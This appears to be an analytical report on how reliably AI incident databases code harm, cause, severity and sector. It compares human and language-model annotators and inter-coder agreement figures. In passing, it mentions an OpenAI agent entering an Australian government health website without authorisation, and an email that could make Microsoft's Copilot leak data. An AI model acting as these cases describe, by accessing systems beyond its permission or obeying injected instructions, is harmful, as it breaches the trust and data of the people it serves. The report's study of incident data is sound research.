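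CSET made two choices to limit such disagreements. Annotators distinguished actual harm from near misses and from more distant risks only when the harm was tangible. They recorded only three kinds of intangible harm: harmful content, unequal treatment based on a protected characteristic, and violations of rights or democratic norms. An earlier, broader edition of the taxonomy included psychological harm, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page lists in 18 of the 100 incidents it covers. In a chart combining the two editions, psychological harm would seem to disappear only because CSET stopped recording it as a category.

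### Two annotators and no agreement figure

Two CSET annotators classified each incident independently. Colleagues then reviewed the labels, and CSET checked a random selection before publication. CSET could easily have calculated the agreement between the two annotators, but it doesn't appear to have published a figure.

Someone else could probably calculate how often the annotators agreed. The AIID has separate entries for individual annotators, including *CSETv1_Annotator-1* and *CSETv1_Annotator-3*, and offers the whole database for download. Nobody seems to have published an agreement figure based on these labels. Many of the questions take the answers yes, no or maybe, so the calculation would be simple. The main thing to check would be whether the labels date from before the peer review. If annotators changed their answers afterwards, they would appear to agree more than they really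 did.

Some disagreements would come from the codebook. Annotators had to code whether the incident was a test by developers or researchers in operational conditions, but the definition lists both yes and no as the answer for a test in controlled conditions. This looks like a mistake in copying from the previous question, and sensible annotators may have ignored it.

A less obvious problem is that the required link between the AI system and the harm is defined in two ways. Hoffmann and Frase require that the harm would not have occurred without the AI's behaviour, but the annotators' instructions require only that it "may not have occurred" if the technology had acted differently. An annotator who applied the stricter standard would reject some incidents that a colleague using the looser one would accept.

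### Known and potential causes

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF), which Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor published in 2022, deals with causes. For each incident, the coder records what the system was for, which technology it used and which technical failure led to the harm. In 2024, 188 AIID incidents had GMF labels and 214 had CSET labels, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*. The CSET count is lower than CSET's own figure of "nearly 300", and neither source explains the gap.

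News stories rarely identify a technical fault, so GMF coders mark each label as "known" or "potential". Suppose a delivery robot hits a cyclist. If investigators found that its software mistook the cyclist for a shadow, the coder can record that failure as known. If the article only says that the robot did not stop, the coder might record the same failure as potential. Coders also save the relevant passage and their reasoning, so a later editor can revise the label when more evidence comes out.

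These tags record uncertainty that a single label would hide, but analysts have to decide which tags to count. Counting only known failures over-represents incidents that somebody investigated, such as fatal car crashes. Counting potential failures as well mixes findings with expert guesses. In a reliability test, the two coders could also agree on the failure but disagree on the tag, and a researcher would have to decide whether that counts as agreement.

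GMF also has a narrower scope than CSET's taxonomy because it covers only technical failures. Under CSET's test, deepfake pornography is an AI harm caused by misuse, but it falls outside GMF if the image generator worked as intended. Misuse made up 43% of the incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues coded, so a chart of GMF failures would give little information about a large part of the data.

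### The Dutch benefits scandal under both taxonomies

In *Lessons for Editors*, Kevin Paeth and colleagues describe four problems they encountered as editors or saw in the two taxonomies. It can be unclear when an incident began and ended, whether similar harms are one incident or many, how to record harm to society as a whole, and what the facts were. Incident 101 involves all four to some degree.

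The Dutch tax authority looked for fraud in childcare benefits using a risk model that treated a second nationality as a sign of high risk. The authority wrongly accused thousands of families, stopped their payments and drove many into debt. Authorities took many children into foster care, and the government eventually resigned.

The type of harm is fairly easy to code with CSET's taxonomy. The families lost money, which is tangible harm, and the authority treated immigrants differently, which is intangible harm. The test for AI harm is harder to apply. A coder needs to know whether the model used machine learning or statistical rules, which CSET excludes. The coder also has to judge whether officials would have accused the same families without the model, and the answer may differ between families.

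The dates are also unclear. Paeth and colleagues point out that nobody knows exactly when the problematic parts of the algorithm came into use, and that the harm to families had no obvious end. The AIID's citation for the incident has a single date, 1 September 2018, so a chart of incidents by year would put the whole scandal in 2018. The chart would also count the scandal as one incident, but if editors had opened a record for each family, those records could outnumber all the others in the database.

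The victims in this case are at least identifiable. Paeth and colleagues contrast it with Incident 348, in which YouTube reportedly recommended more videos about election fraud to people who already doubted the result. It is hard to name a viewer harmed by those recommendations, and the argument for calling it an incident depends on their effect on politics.

A GMF coder would also have to decide whether the Dutch model had a technical failure. If the tax authority chose nationality as a risk factor on purpose, the software may have worked as designed. Even if two coders agreed on every fact, one might record a potential failure, such as biased data or a badly chosen input, while the other might decide that there was no technical failure.

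Paeth and colleagues base this on their experience and report no agreement figures for either taxonomy. They write that clearer definitions and examples reduced but did not remove the differences between CSET's annotators, partly because the annotators had different cultural and personal experiences.

### AIAAIC's volunteers and an early security pilot

AIAAIC's volunteers used their disagreements to revise their taxonomy. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a working group of more than 25 people who sorted harms into nine types and 69 more specific harms. Between February and April 2024, members made over 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents in nine rounds of labelling. After each round, they looked for incidents they had disagreed on and rewrote the definitions.

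Abercrombie and colleagues' software calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident. They treated the average as their main indicator of progress and expected it to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. But they don't report any of the values, so readers can't tell whether the average rose or what it was at the end.

A high alpha would also have been hard to interpret, because the people who labelled the incidents had written the definitions themselves and, after nine rounds, would have known how their colleagues thought. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy. Members of the group also picked some of the 39 incidents because they were clearly different from one another, so the incidents were not a random sample of the repository.

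An earlier pilot of a taxonomy for AI security incidents found a mean Jaccard overlap of 0.71 between coders, but it covered only five incidents. Jaccard overlap is the number of labels that both coders chose, divided by the number that at least one of them chose. If one coder picks fraud and data theft, and the other picks those two and reputational damage, the overlap is 2/3, or 0.67. The measure suits fields that accept several values, but it does not correct for chance agreement, so 0.71 is not comparable with an alpha or kappa of 0.71. With five incidents, the mean would drop by 0.10 if the overlap on one of them fell from 1 to 0.5.

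### 1,331 incidents involving children

*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, published in October 2026, gives much better evidence. Jiao, Chen and colleagues coded 1,331 reported incidents that involved children, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AIID. They assigned each incident one "internal" harm (to a child or small group), one "external" harm (to society or an institution) and one primary failure mode. Two researchers coded independently and then settled their differences by discussion. To measure reliability, Jiao and colleagues compared the labels from before that discussion for a random sample of 150 incidents.

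| Field | Measure | Agreement before discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Harm category | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.73 |
| Failure mode | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.67 |
| Worst-case flag | Cohen's kappa | 0.58 |

Both alphas are in the range that Krippendorff accepts only for tentative conclusions, and the one for failure mode is just above the lower limit. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge this and call all their findings about failure modes provisional. They don't say whether the 0.73 refers to internal harm, external harm or both.

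If the 150 incidents had the same mix of failure modes as the published totals for the full dataset, the coders would have agreed on about 18% by chance. An alpha of 0.67 would then mean that they chose different failure modes for about 41 incidents (27%). The same method suggests that they chose different harm categories for about 30 incidents (20%).

The coders had the most trouble with two distinctions. One was between violating contextual norms (using AI in a way that breaks expectations about safety or age) and failing to comply with rules or regulations. Snap releasing a chatbot in an app with many young users is an example of the first, and Amazon keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked it to delete them is an example of the second. A case could easily be both. The other distinction was between improper and malicious use, which often depends on what the user intended.

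These disagreements matter more for some results than for others. Norm violations are the most common failure mode (398 incidents), followed by malicious use (228) and noncompliance (227), so a single changed label could reverse second and third place. Norm violations and noncompliance belong to a broader family of human, organisational and deployment failures (779 incidents), while improper and malicious use belong to the misuse family (297). If coders confuse two modes in the same family, the family's total doesn't change. The finding that failures of the model itself are a minority (196 incidents) is therefore safer than any ranking of individual failure modes, though the study gives no agreement figure for the families.

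The names of the harm categories can also be misleading. An AI weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed him. Jiao and colleagues code the internal harm as a loss of rights and freedoms, which they put under "autonomy". Their internal category for human rights and civil liberties has only two incidents, so someone who read just the category names would conclude that AI systems hardly ever violate children's rights.

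Even the same label can mean different things in different taxonomies. Jiao and colleagues use "sexualization" for making a sexual depiction of a child, the specific harm they recorded most often. Abercrombie and colleagues define "sexualisation" as sexual interest in a technology. A researcher who merged the two datasets by label would combine unrelated events.

### Why cause is harder to code than harm

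Reporters can usually find out that a car hit someone or that a scam victim lost money, but rarely why the software failed, because the evidence is in logs and design documents that the company holds. Sometimes nobody has the evidence because, as Paeth and colleagues note, systems may not record enough about their operation, and logs can be corrupted or destroyed. Someone coding a news story has only what it reports and can't interview the people involved, as a hospital investigator can.

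To say that an AI system caused a harm, the coder also has to judge what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. The coder doesn't have to make this judgment to code the type of harm, such as a broken arm.

Most failures also have several causes, and many codebooks allow only one. Jiao and colleagues choose the "most proximal" cause, meaning the one most directly involved in the harm. In the Baltimore case, they chose the detector's unreliability and listed the lack of a human check before the police response as a contributing factor. A second coder could reasonably argue that the missing check was closer to the harm, since a false alarm that staff had dismissed would not have led to handcuffs. Coding it that way would move the incident from model failures to organisational failures.

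The figures from the study of children fit this explanation but don't prove it. With 150 incidents, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.64 to 0.82 for harm category and 0.58 to 0.76 for failure mode. They overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

In CSET's first 100 incidents, however, whether harm occurred seems to have been harder to code than the cause of failure. Annotators marked the cause as unknown or unclear in 22 cases, but could not tell whether harm had occurred or only nearly occurred in 44. One reason may be that the cause categories were very broad. "Specification", the most common, covers any system whose behaviour did not match what its designer or operator wanted, so a coder can apply it to many failures without knowing much about them. Whether harm occurred can also be unclear. Visible injuries and financial losses are easier to code than causes,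 but intangible harms such as distress and damage to society may not be.

Reliability also depends on whether coders may answer "unknown". Jiao and colleagues left the internal harm blank in 112 incidents because the reports did not support a category, yet they gave every incident a failure mode. This is partly because they had excluded reports with too little detail. Still, news stories are unlikely to reveal the main cause of all 1,331 incidents, so some of the labels are probably best guesses.

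### Doubtful labels in the Agent Incident Registry

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) leaves more fields blank. The registry has 487 records about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks using software tools or other delegated powers. For 390 records, the sources don't show whether any safeguard worked or failed. The agent's access to its tools is unknown in all 487. The researchers left both fields out of their analysis. They disclose a conflict of interest, since their employer sells security products for AI agents.

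One person assigned or settled the original labels, and a second person checked every record. The second reviewer could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues report no agreement figure. They are right not to, because a reviewer who sees a plausible label will often accept it, even if they would have chosen a different one on their own.

Kumar and colleagues marked 113 records in which the agent's causal role was debatable and tested how much those records affected the results. By their original labels, the agent itself acted in 380 records, and 124 of these (33%) involved actual harm. Without the debatable records, the share is 32%. When they reassigned them to produce the lowest and highest possible shares, they got 27% and 42%.

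Other databases could easily copy this method, since it needs no second coder. But it covers only the doubts that the curators noticed. A wrong label that they were confident about does not widen the range. The test also varies only the agent's role, so it does not account for errors in the harm labels.

### Recording the worst case

The worst-case flag was the least reliable field in the study of children. Jiao and colleagues included incidents in which a child plausibly suffered harm or faced a credible risk of it, and they added the flag when they could not confirm from the reports that the harm had fully occurred. They don't say how many incidents have the flag, and their overview of the dataset's columns doesn't list it.

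Two coders can reach a kappa of 0.58 and still disagree substantially about which incidents deserve the flag. If each coder flagged a quarter of the 150 incidents, they would disagree on about 24, and both would have flagged only about half of the incidents that at least one of them flagged.

Possible harm is worth recording, but not in the same field as actual harm. A school considering a weapons detector should know about close calls as well as injuries, and the first news report often appears before anyone knows how badly someone was hurt. Jiao and colleagues define physical and health harm as direct bodily harm, injury or death, but one of their examples is a Waymo robotaxi that endangered children by failing to stop for a school bus. The other taxonomies would record such an event separately from an injury.

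| Taxonomy | A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus and no child is hurt |
|---|---|
| CSET (Hoffmann and Frase) | Near miss if a child was in immediate danger, otherwise a "harm issue" |
| AIAAIC (Abercrombie and colleagues) | Physical harm, marked "potential" |
| Children's incidents (Jiao and colleagues) | Physical and health harm, probably with a worst-case flag |
| Agent Incident Registry (Kumar and colleagues) | No realised harm |

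Coding incidents by the worst harm they could have caused also pushes records towards the most serious categories. Almost any driving error could kill someone, so a coder can code nearly all of them as physical harm. If newspapers then cover more robotaxi near misses, physical harm to children will appear to rise even if no more children are hurt.

Only 184 of the 487 records in the Agent Incident Registry involve actual harm. Most of the others are security flaws that researchers demonstrated or reported, such as an email that could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak data. If coders had recorded the worst plausible outcome for each of these flaws, the registry would show more than twice as many harmful events. In the study of children, 85 incidents are labelled as physical and health harm, but finding out how many of those children were injured would require going back to the reports.

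## Incidents and sectors assigned by software in the OECD monitor

CSET and the other groups in the previous section had people read each incident. In the OECD's monitor, AIM, software does everything from deciding whether a news story describes an AI incident to choosing its industry. Grobelnik, Massri and colleagues, who helped to build AIM, describe it as fully automatic in their Slovenian paper *Pojavljanje incidentov ob uporabi Umetne Inteligence* (2024), and mention manual checking only as an idea for the future.

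### From news stories to labelled records

Each day Event Registry passes AIM about 1,000 events (groups of articles about the same happening) with tags such as "facial recognition" or "self-driving car". The OECD describes four further steps:

1. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI language model, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem irrelevant. The larger GPT-4o sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
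2. The models then classify each article in the event from its own text, and the event takes the most common label. If an event starts as an incident but two of its three articles come out as hazards, it becomes a hazard.
3. A third model, o3-mini, writes the title, summary and labels from three articles by different outlets, chosen by how highly each outlet ranks in its own country.
4. The software finds the ten existing records with the most similar summaries, and o3-mini decides whether the new event belongs with any of them. If not, AIM gets a new record.

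The votes in the second step all come from the same software reading different articles, not from a panel of coders. If ten newspapers print the same agency story, that version of events could get ten votes. o3-mini assigns the labels when the record enters AIM, so if a crash victim dies in hospital a week later, the record may still list an injury.

The OECD includes severity among the labels, but the records in its public list in late 2026 don't show it as a separate field. Instead, the harm types divide physical harm into injury and death. The older software used a four-step severity scale of death, serious injury, non-physical or very minor harm, and hazard. That scale mixed up how bad a harm was with whether it had happened.

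The OECD dates the current method to November 2024, but OpenAI did not release o3-mini until January 2025. Another model must therefore have written the labels for the first few months, unless the OECD has redone them. The OECD named the same three models in September 2025 and in December 2026, and by the later date they were far behind the best available. Its description of the method is out of date in at least one respect, because it omits two categories, "complementary information" and "beneficial use", that appear in the machine-written reasons beside recent records.

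The OECD is also relabelling its older records with the new method, which seems to have changed the totals. AIM had 12,883 records at the end of August 2024, according to Grobelnik and colleagues, and about 19,660 in early December 2026. It grew by an average of about 8 records a day over that period, but by about 30 a day between 12 November and 6 December 2026. Either AIM used to add far fewer records a day, or the relabelling has removed many old ones.

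### The only published test is of the old software

The only accuracy figures for AIM seem to come from the OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the software used before November 2024. That software was a smaller language model trained on 766 examples of AI incidents and 996 similar examples that were not incidents. The developers tested it on another 339 examples.

| Task | Precision | Recall | F1 |
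|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting an AI incident | 89 | 90 | 90 |
| Severity | 76 | 76 | 76 |
| Harm type | 57 | 57 | 57 |
| Affected stakeholders | 69 | 66 | 67 |
| Industry | Not published | Not published | Not published |

Precision is the share of positive answers that were right, recall (or sensitivity) is the share of true cases found, and F1 combines the two. The software had an F1 of 90 for detecting incidents, but software that called every example an incident would have scored 84, because 245 of the 339 test examples were real incidents. The published figures imply that the software wrongly flagged about 27 of the 94 non-incidents, or 29%.

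The developers had chosen difficult non-incidents, so the software's false-positive rate on ordinary news was probably much lower. It would still have to be very low to keep false records rare, because nearly all AI news is about something other than incidents or hazards. If 30 of a day's 1,000 events are real incidents or hazards, and the software wrongly accepts 3% of the other 970, it adds about 29 false records, and about half of the day's new records are wrong. The same problem applies to the current models, and the OECD doesn't appear to have published any test of them.

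For harm type, the old software chose one of seven values, and its choice matched the reference label in only 57% of examples. It was given only the sentence that mentioned the incident and the two after it. The current models are given whole articles, so they probably do better, but how much better is unknown. The OECD doesn't say who wrote the reference labels or how often two people would have agreed on them, so the right answer may have been debatable in some of the 43% that didn't match.

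Recent records show that the software is inconsistent even in separating incidents from hazards. One record in the OECD's list of 12 November 2026 concerns a police warning in Hyderabad. Its summary refers to hackers whose use of AI agents is "resulting in significant financial fraud", but the software classified the event as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred yet. In December, it classified a similar report about AI-written phishing emails in Hungary as an incident. Another record in the December list concerns US officials accused of obstructing investigations into smuggled Nvidia chips. The software classified this as an incident because it treated the chips as AI systems and the obstruction as the harm, but it assigned no industry, stakeholder or harm type.

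### Whose industry?

The industry field has the least evidence behind it. The old list had 21 values, from agriculture to travel, and the current one also has "general or personal use". A record can have several industries or none. Of the 20 newest records in early December, seven had two industries and two had none. The OECD's description of its method has no rule on whether to record the industry of the developer, the deployer or the victim.

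Other databases have a similar field. AIAAIC calls it "sector", and CSET calls it "sector of deployment", which indicates that coders should record where the system was in use. Allmendinger and colleagues state the rule more explicitly in their codebook, which offers 47 domains. Coders must record the sector in which the system was used, never the kind of system.

Suppose a hospital buys a program from a software company to rank job applicants, and the program unfairly marks down older nurses. The developer is in the software industry, the deployer is in health care, and the harm happens in recruitment.

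| Field | What it describes | Likely label |
|---|---|---|
| CSET, sector of deployment | Where the system was in use | Health |
| AIAAIC, sector | Open to interpretation from the name alone | Health, or technology if the coder focuses on the vendor |
| AIM, industry | No published rule | Healthcare, business support services, or both; perhaps IT |
| Allmendinger and colleagues, domain | What the system was used for | Employment and management of workers |

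All of these labels are reasonable, but they suit different purposes. Someone studying AI in hospitals would find the case through CSET's field but might miss it in Allmendinger and colleagues' data. A count of risks to patients should exclude the case because no patient was involved, but a "health" label doesn't show that.

AIM's software seems to switch between these readings from one record to the next. When the airline Qantas planned to cut 850 office jobs, partly because of AI, the software assigned the sector "mobility and autonomous vehicles", presumably because Qantas is in transport, although no vehicle was involved. It put a survey about workers rehired after AI had replaced them under "business processes and support services", which describes the work. It put a fraudster's use of ChatGPT to forge a takeover bid under "financial and insurance services", the sector where the harm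 occurred.

The education label is just as mixed. In the OECD's list of 22 November, it covers pupils in Bologna who made pornographic images of classmates, candidates who cheated in an Argentine medical exam, and hackers who broke into university servers in East Asia. No school or university deployed the AI system in any of these cases. A count of incidents in "education and training" therefore can't show how safely schools use AI.

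Nobody seems to have published an agreement figure for the sector field in any of these databases, though Allmendinger and colleagues report kappas for five other fields. The country field has had similar problems. Grobelnik and colleagues searched AIM for Slovenia in 2024 and found two records. One was about Microsoft's rising carbon emissions, and its link to Slovenia was an article's remark that the company used more electricity than the country.

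### 600 incidents labelled as affecting workers

A researcher studying whether AI harms workers might simply filter AIM by stakeholder, as *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?* (Ledford, 2025) did in August 2024. The search covered the United States from January 2023 and returned 6,744 news reports on 600 incidents that the old software had labelled as affecting workers.

Ledford found that AIM marked 35% of the 600 worker-related records, or about 210, as future threats rather than past events, compared with 25% of all its records. In health care, the share was 69%. The worker-related records were also concentrated in arts and entertainment, where the Hollywood strikes had drawn heavy coverage. Ledford warns that such coverage bears little relation to how exposed each industry's workers are to harm from AI.

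The label covered both people whose work AI had replaced or changed and people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure at work. These groups have different problems, and a regulator would need to separate them.

Ledford mainly counted labels in AIM, but read more closely in the AIID, which had no filter for workers. Ledford searched the AIID's 721 incidents for terms such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace", found 126 with a match, and judged that 57 of these were about harm to workers that had already occurred. All six incidents that matched "scheduling" qualified, but only 11 of the 33 that matched "compensation" did, since many of the others involved payments to consumers or the internal affairs of AI companies. Articles about the same incident also differed in whether they treated it as a labour issue.

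The 600 and the 57 count different things. The 600 covers 19 months in one country and includes threats, while the 57 covers a whole database and excludes them. But more than half of the AIID's keyword matches were rejected when someone read them, and nobody has published a similar check of AIM's 600. In the OECD's test, 31% of the old software's stakeholder labels were wrong. If that average held for workers, about 185 of the 600 would be mislabeled.

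Ledford concludes that neither database is detailed or reliable enough to guide policy on protecting workers. Ledford gives stronger evidence that the databases lack needed vocabulary than that they contain many errors, because the study did not measure the error rate. Ledford also doesn't report a second coder for the 57.

### One event in several records, and several events in one

News clustering produces duplicates when a story returns to the news. AIM collects articles about an event for up to four days, and the OECD warns that the software is likely to treat later articles as a separate event. Serious incidents are especially prone to duplication because the lawsuits, inquiries and new laws that follow them usually come months later.

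In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health website without authorisation. AIM's November lists have two records that appear to describe this breach, one prompted by the prime minister's plan for an AI regulator and the other by a government review.

| Field | Record dated 10 November | Record dated 20 November |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | Government | Government; digital security |
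| Affected stakeholders | Government | General public; government |
| Harm type | Public interest; reputational | Human or fundamental rights |
| Autonomy level | High | High |

A monthly chart of incidents would show two breaches in November and might show none in June. The pair is also a crude reliability test, because the software in effect coded one event twice. It assigned the same autonomy level both times but entirely different harm types. The articles may explain some of the difference, since a story about a regulator will stress other things than a story about medical data. The two records of the Bitcoin sell-off in December, described earlier, differed in a similar way. Researchers could collect a few hundred such pairs and calculate a kappa for every field.

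Other repeats are harder to classify. Besides the two Bitcoin records, the December list includes records of Binance funding work on encryption, Google and Mozilla dropping an encryption standard, and regulators telling banks to upgrade their encryption. These are separate events, but all stem from the fear that AI will break current encryption. A count of hazards would include at least five entries about that fear in two days.

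Some records are composites that combine separate stories. One December record covers a humanoid robot that Samsung plans to unveil, Chinese proposals to limit emotional attachment to robots, and military robots from the Chinese company Norinco. The software labelled the whole record with physical injury and psychological harm, so a reader can't tell which harm goes with which story. A composite can also come from a single article about a trend. AIM counts AI-enabled fraud across Brazil, with estimated losses of up to 57.8 billion reais a year, as one incident, the same as a drunk driver whose self-driving Tesla hit construction equipment in Indiana.

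### How 6,129 incidents remained

Allmendinger and colleagues had to deal with all of this before using AIM's data. Their screening for actual harm also removed events that didn't involve AI, such as ordinary malware and IT failures. After they merged duplicates, 6,129 incidents found only in AIM remained.

Allmendinger and colleagues don't appear to report how many records they dropped or merged, but a rough estimate is possible. The OECD's AIM had about 18,579 records around 22 October 2026. If it had been growing by 17 to 30 records a day, it had between 17,000 and 18,000 on 8 September, when they took their data. On that basis, only about a third of AIM's records became separate incidents in their dataset.

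The two-thirds of records that were removed were not all mistakes. AIM includes hazards on purpose, and 12 of the 20 newest records in early December were hazards. Other records were removed because they described an incident already in the AIID or AIAAIC, and a few because they were from before 2016. The estimate can't separate these from false alarms and duplicates, but it does show that citing AIM's total as a number of AI incidents would be very misleading.

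### Breadth and speed against these errors

AIM's great advantage is its broad coverage. An AIID editor had to search for scams in Southeastern Europe, while AIM's lists for November and early December include cases from Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Hungary that no one had to search for. New events usually appear within four days. No volunteer project could read 1,000 news events a day. Without AIM, most of the incidents in Allmendinger and colleagues' dataset would be missing.

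The monitor also has a rough denominator, because its software counts the AI events it examines. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a talk the developers gave in January, reported that the number of incidents was rising but that their share of AI-related events was stable. This share is more informative than a count alone, but it measures media coverage, not how often people come to harm while using AI. The OECD is careful about this distinction in *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026), which sorts the records into 14 themes and describes changes in their share of coverage.

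AIM has not used a single fixed procedure, because its method changed in November 2024 and some of its categories seem to have changed since. Software does avoid the inconsistency caused by tired coders or new volunteers with different habits, but a fixed procedure can repeat the same error thousands of times. Analysts could correct for that error if someone had measured it.

For now, AIM is more useful for finding cases than for counting them by industry or stakeholder, where its totals are poor. The missing test would be inexpensive and could have two people independently label 400 randomly chosen records using the original articles. Their labels would show how much people agree on each field and allow an estimate of the software's error rate to within about five percentage points.

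## Severity rated by people and by language models in the MIT tracker

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to relabel incidents from the AIID and rate how severe the harm was. Its team has compared several models with human experts on a small sample, whereas nobody has published a test of the models that now label incidents in the OECD's monitor. When two experts rated severity independently, their weighted kappa was only 0.31. The measures differ, but this is far below the 0.73 that Jiao and colleagues found for the type of harm in incidents involving children.

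### How the tracker labels an incident

Simon Mylius built the tracker as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and it is now part of the MIT AI Risk Initiative. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes calling a language model twice for each incident. In the first call, the model reads the reports attached to the AIID record, summarises them, lists the harms they mention, and labels the cause and the kind of risk. In the second, it rates how severe each harm was. The tracker also places the incident in one of the EU AI Act's four risk tiers.

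The severity call receives only structured information about the harms, without the commentary from the original reports, because Mylius found that the commentary contributed to wrong labels. If it were included, a columnist who called a chatbot's error a disaster could push up the rating. But the severity call depends on an earlier call that lists the harms, so if the model overlooks a financial loss there, it can't rate that loss.

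The tool stores a short justification for every label. If an incident has a high rating for financial loss, a reader can check whether the justification cites a sum of money and whether that sum appears in the articles. According to a June notice (AI Incident Tracker, 2025), the tool now also lists ambiguities and alternative interpretations, which point reviewers to doubtful cases. These notes make errors easier to find, but a model can write a plausible justification for a wrong label.

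Before the pilot, the main evidence of accuracy was a set of spot-checks. Mylius estimated that around 20% of incidents might have a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, with a much wider gap in some cases. The scale apparently ran from 0 to 10 at the time, and the tracker switched to a scale of 1 to 5 two months later. Two points is a much bigger error on the new scale, so the 20% estimate is weak evidence about the current ratings. Mylius doesn't say whether the people doing the checks had already seen the tool's ratings.

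### Two experts and eight models

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes the pilot. The team chose 10 AIID incidents, one from each of the seven domains in its risk taxonomy and a second from each of the three most common domains. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports and labelled each incident independently, using the same criteria and instructions as the models. They were not allowed to look anything up or use what they already knew about an incident. They then discussed their disagreements and settled on consensus labels.

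The team then compared eight models' ratings with the consensus. Four models were from Anthropic (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6), two from Google (Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Gemma 3 27B), one from OpenAI (GPT 5.2) and one from Moonshot AI (Kimi K2.5). The tracker was using Sonnet 4 at the time, so the team was also using the pilot to look for a replacement. All eight models are older than Claude Opus 5.5, which Allmendinger and colleagues used a few months later.

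The team calculated kappa with quadratic weights for the two taxonomies with ordered values, severity and EU risk level. For the other three, it used percent agreement, which it calls exact match.

| Taxonomy | What the coder decides | Ratings in the pilot | Models with the original instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity | A level from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for each of ten types of harm | 100 | Several met or beat the experts' kappa of 0.31 |
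| EU AI Act risk level | Minimal, limited, high or unacceptable risk | 10 | Generally well below the experts' kappa of 0.56, with four models below zero |
| Cause | Whether a person or an AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment | 30 | All eight comfortably beat the experts' exact match |
| Domain | One of seven kinds of risk, such as malicious actors | 10 | Most were close to the experts, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was clearly above them |
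| Subdomain | One of 24 narrower kinds of risk | 10 | The models that fell short did so by about one incident |

Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Gemma 3 27B and GPT 5.2 did worse than chance on the EU risk level. Yet Gemma 3 27B was among the three best models on severity, and Gemini 3 Flash Preview was the best on domain. A model can therefore be good at coding one field and poor at another, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

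When the models chose the wrong EU tier, it was too low 57% of the time and too high 43% of the time. The MIT team thinks the models had trouble telling the tiers' definitions apart. The tiers may also be difficult because they depend mainly on what a system is for, while an incident report is mostly about what went wrong. A coder who reads about a death may choose "high risk" even if the law puts that kind of system in a lower tier. This does not seem to be the models' main problem, because it would have made most of their errors too high.

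To improve the results, the team asked Opus 4.6 to read the models' reasoning, especially where they disagreed with the consensus, and to propose five clarifications to the instructions. The team tested each clarification separately and then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or beat the agreement between the two experts on all five taxonomies.

### Why two experts disagreed about severity

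Each incident needed ten severity ratings, one for each type of harm, but most incidents involve only one or two types. For a faulty legal filing, a reviewer has to rate damage to infrastructure, harm to the environment and eight other types of harm, and will probably write "negligible" for nearly all of them. Agreement on such a common answer does little to raise kappa.

Suppose two reviewers use only levels 1 and 3. They both choose level 1 for 80 of the 100 ratings and level 3 for 5. They disagree on the other 15, with one reviewer giving the higher rating in 8 and the other in 7. They agree on 85% of the ratings, but their kappa is 0.31. At least one reviewer reports more than negligible harm for 20 of the ratings, and both do for only 5 of those.

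The pooled figure may overstate how well the reviewers agreed on severity. They can agree that a deepfake did no damage to the environment without making any real judgment about its severity, and pooling all ten types of harm counts such easy agreements. A separate kappa for each type would show whether they agreed on which incidents caused the worst financial loss or the worst discrimination, but with only ten incidents, those kappas would be too uncertain to use.

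The reports also lack detail. News stories often say that a victim lost "savings" without giving an amount, or that someone went to hospital without saying how badly they were hurt. The reviewers could not look up the missing facts, so one might have assumed a much larger loss than the other. More training would not give them those facts. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* treats uncertainty about severity and the extent of harm as unavoidable in incident reporting.

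Some of the disagreement could come from the scale. The tracker took its original ten types of harm from CSET, but Hoffmann and Frase left severity to future versions of their framework, so the tracker's team had to write its own levels. Mylius says the scale has quantifiable criteria, and according to the 2025 notice, the revised version removed ambiguities. The pilot report doesn't include the criteria, so its readers can't tell whether the experts misapplied a clear rule or didn't have one. Deaths and financial losses are easier to quantify than harm to democratic norms. The tool and the human also differed more often on the qualitative types of harm in Mylius's spot-checks, which is consistent with this explanation.

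The MIT team's explanations for the disagreement include incomplete reports, the need for judgment and differences in the reviewers' experience. The team reasonably calls it unsurprising. But the low figure limits what the comparison with models can prove, because a model can score higher than the experts on severity and still have only fair agreement with the consensus.

### Do the models match people?

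The pilot compared the two people's ratings with each other, but compared the models' ratings with the consensus. These comparisons are not equivalent, because a consensus usually contains fewer mistakes than either person's first ratings.

Suppose two experts each choose the right domain for 80% of incidents and never make the same mistake. They will agree on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of incidents. If their discussion reaches the right answer whenever at least one of them had it, the consensus will be right for 96%. A model that is also right 80% of the time would match the consensus on at least 0.8 × 0.96 = 77% of incidents, so it would appear 13 points more accurate than the experts when it is equally accurate. A model that was right only two-thirds of the time would match the consensus on about 64% and appear as good as an expert.

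Real experts do make the same mistakes, and the more confident person can win a discussion, so the size of the advantage in the pilot is unknown. Comparing each expert with the consensus wouldn't solve the problem, because both experts helped write it. A fairer test would use the experts' labels from before the discussion. It would measure the model's agreement with each expert and compare the average with the experts' agreement with each other. The MIT team already has these labels.

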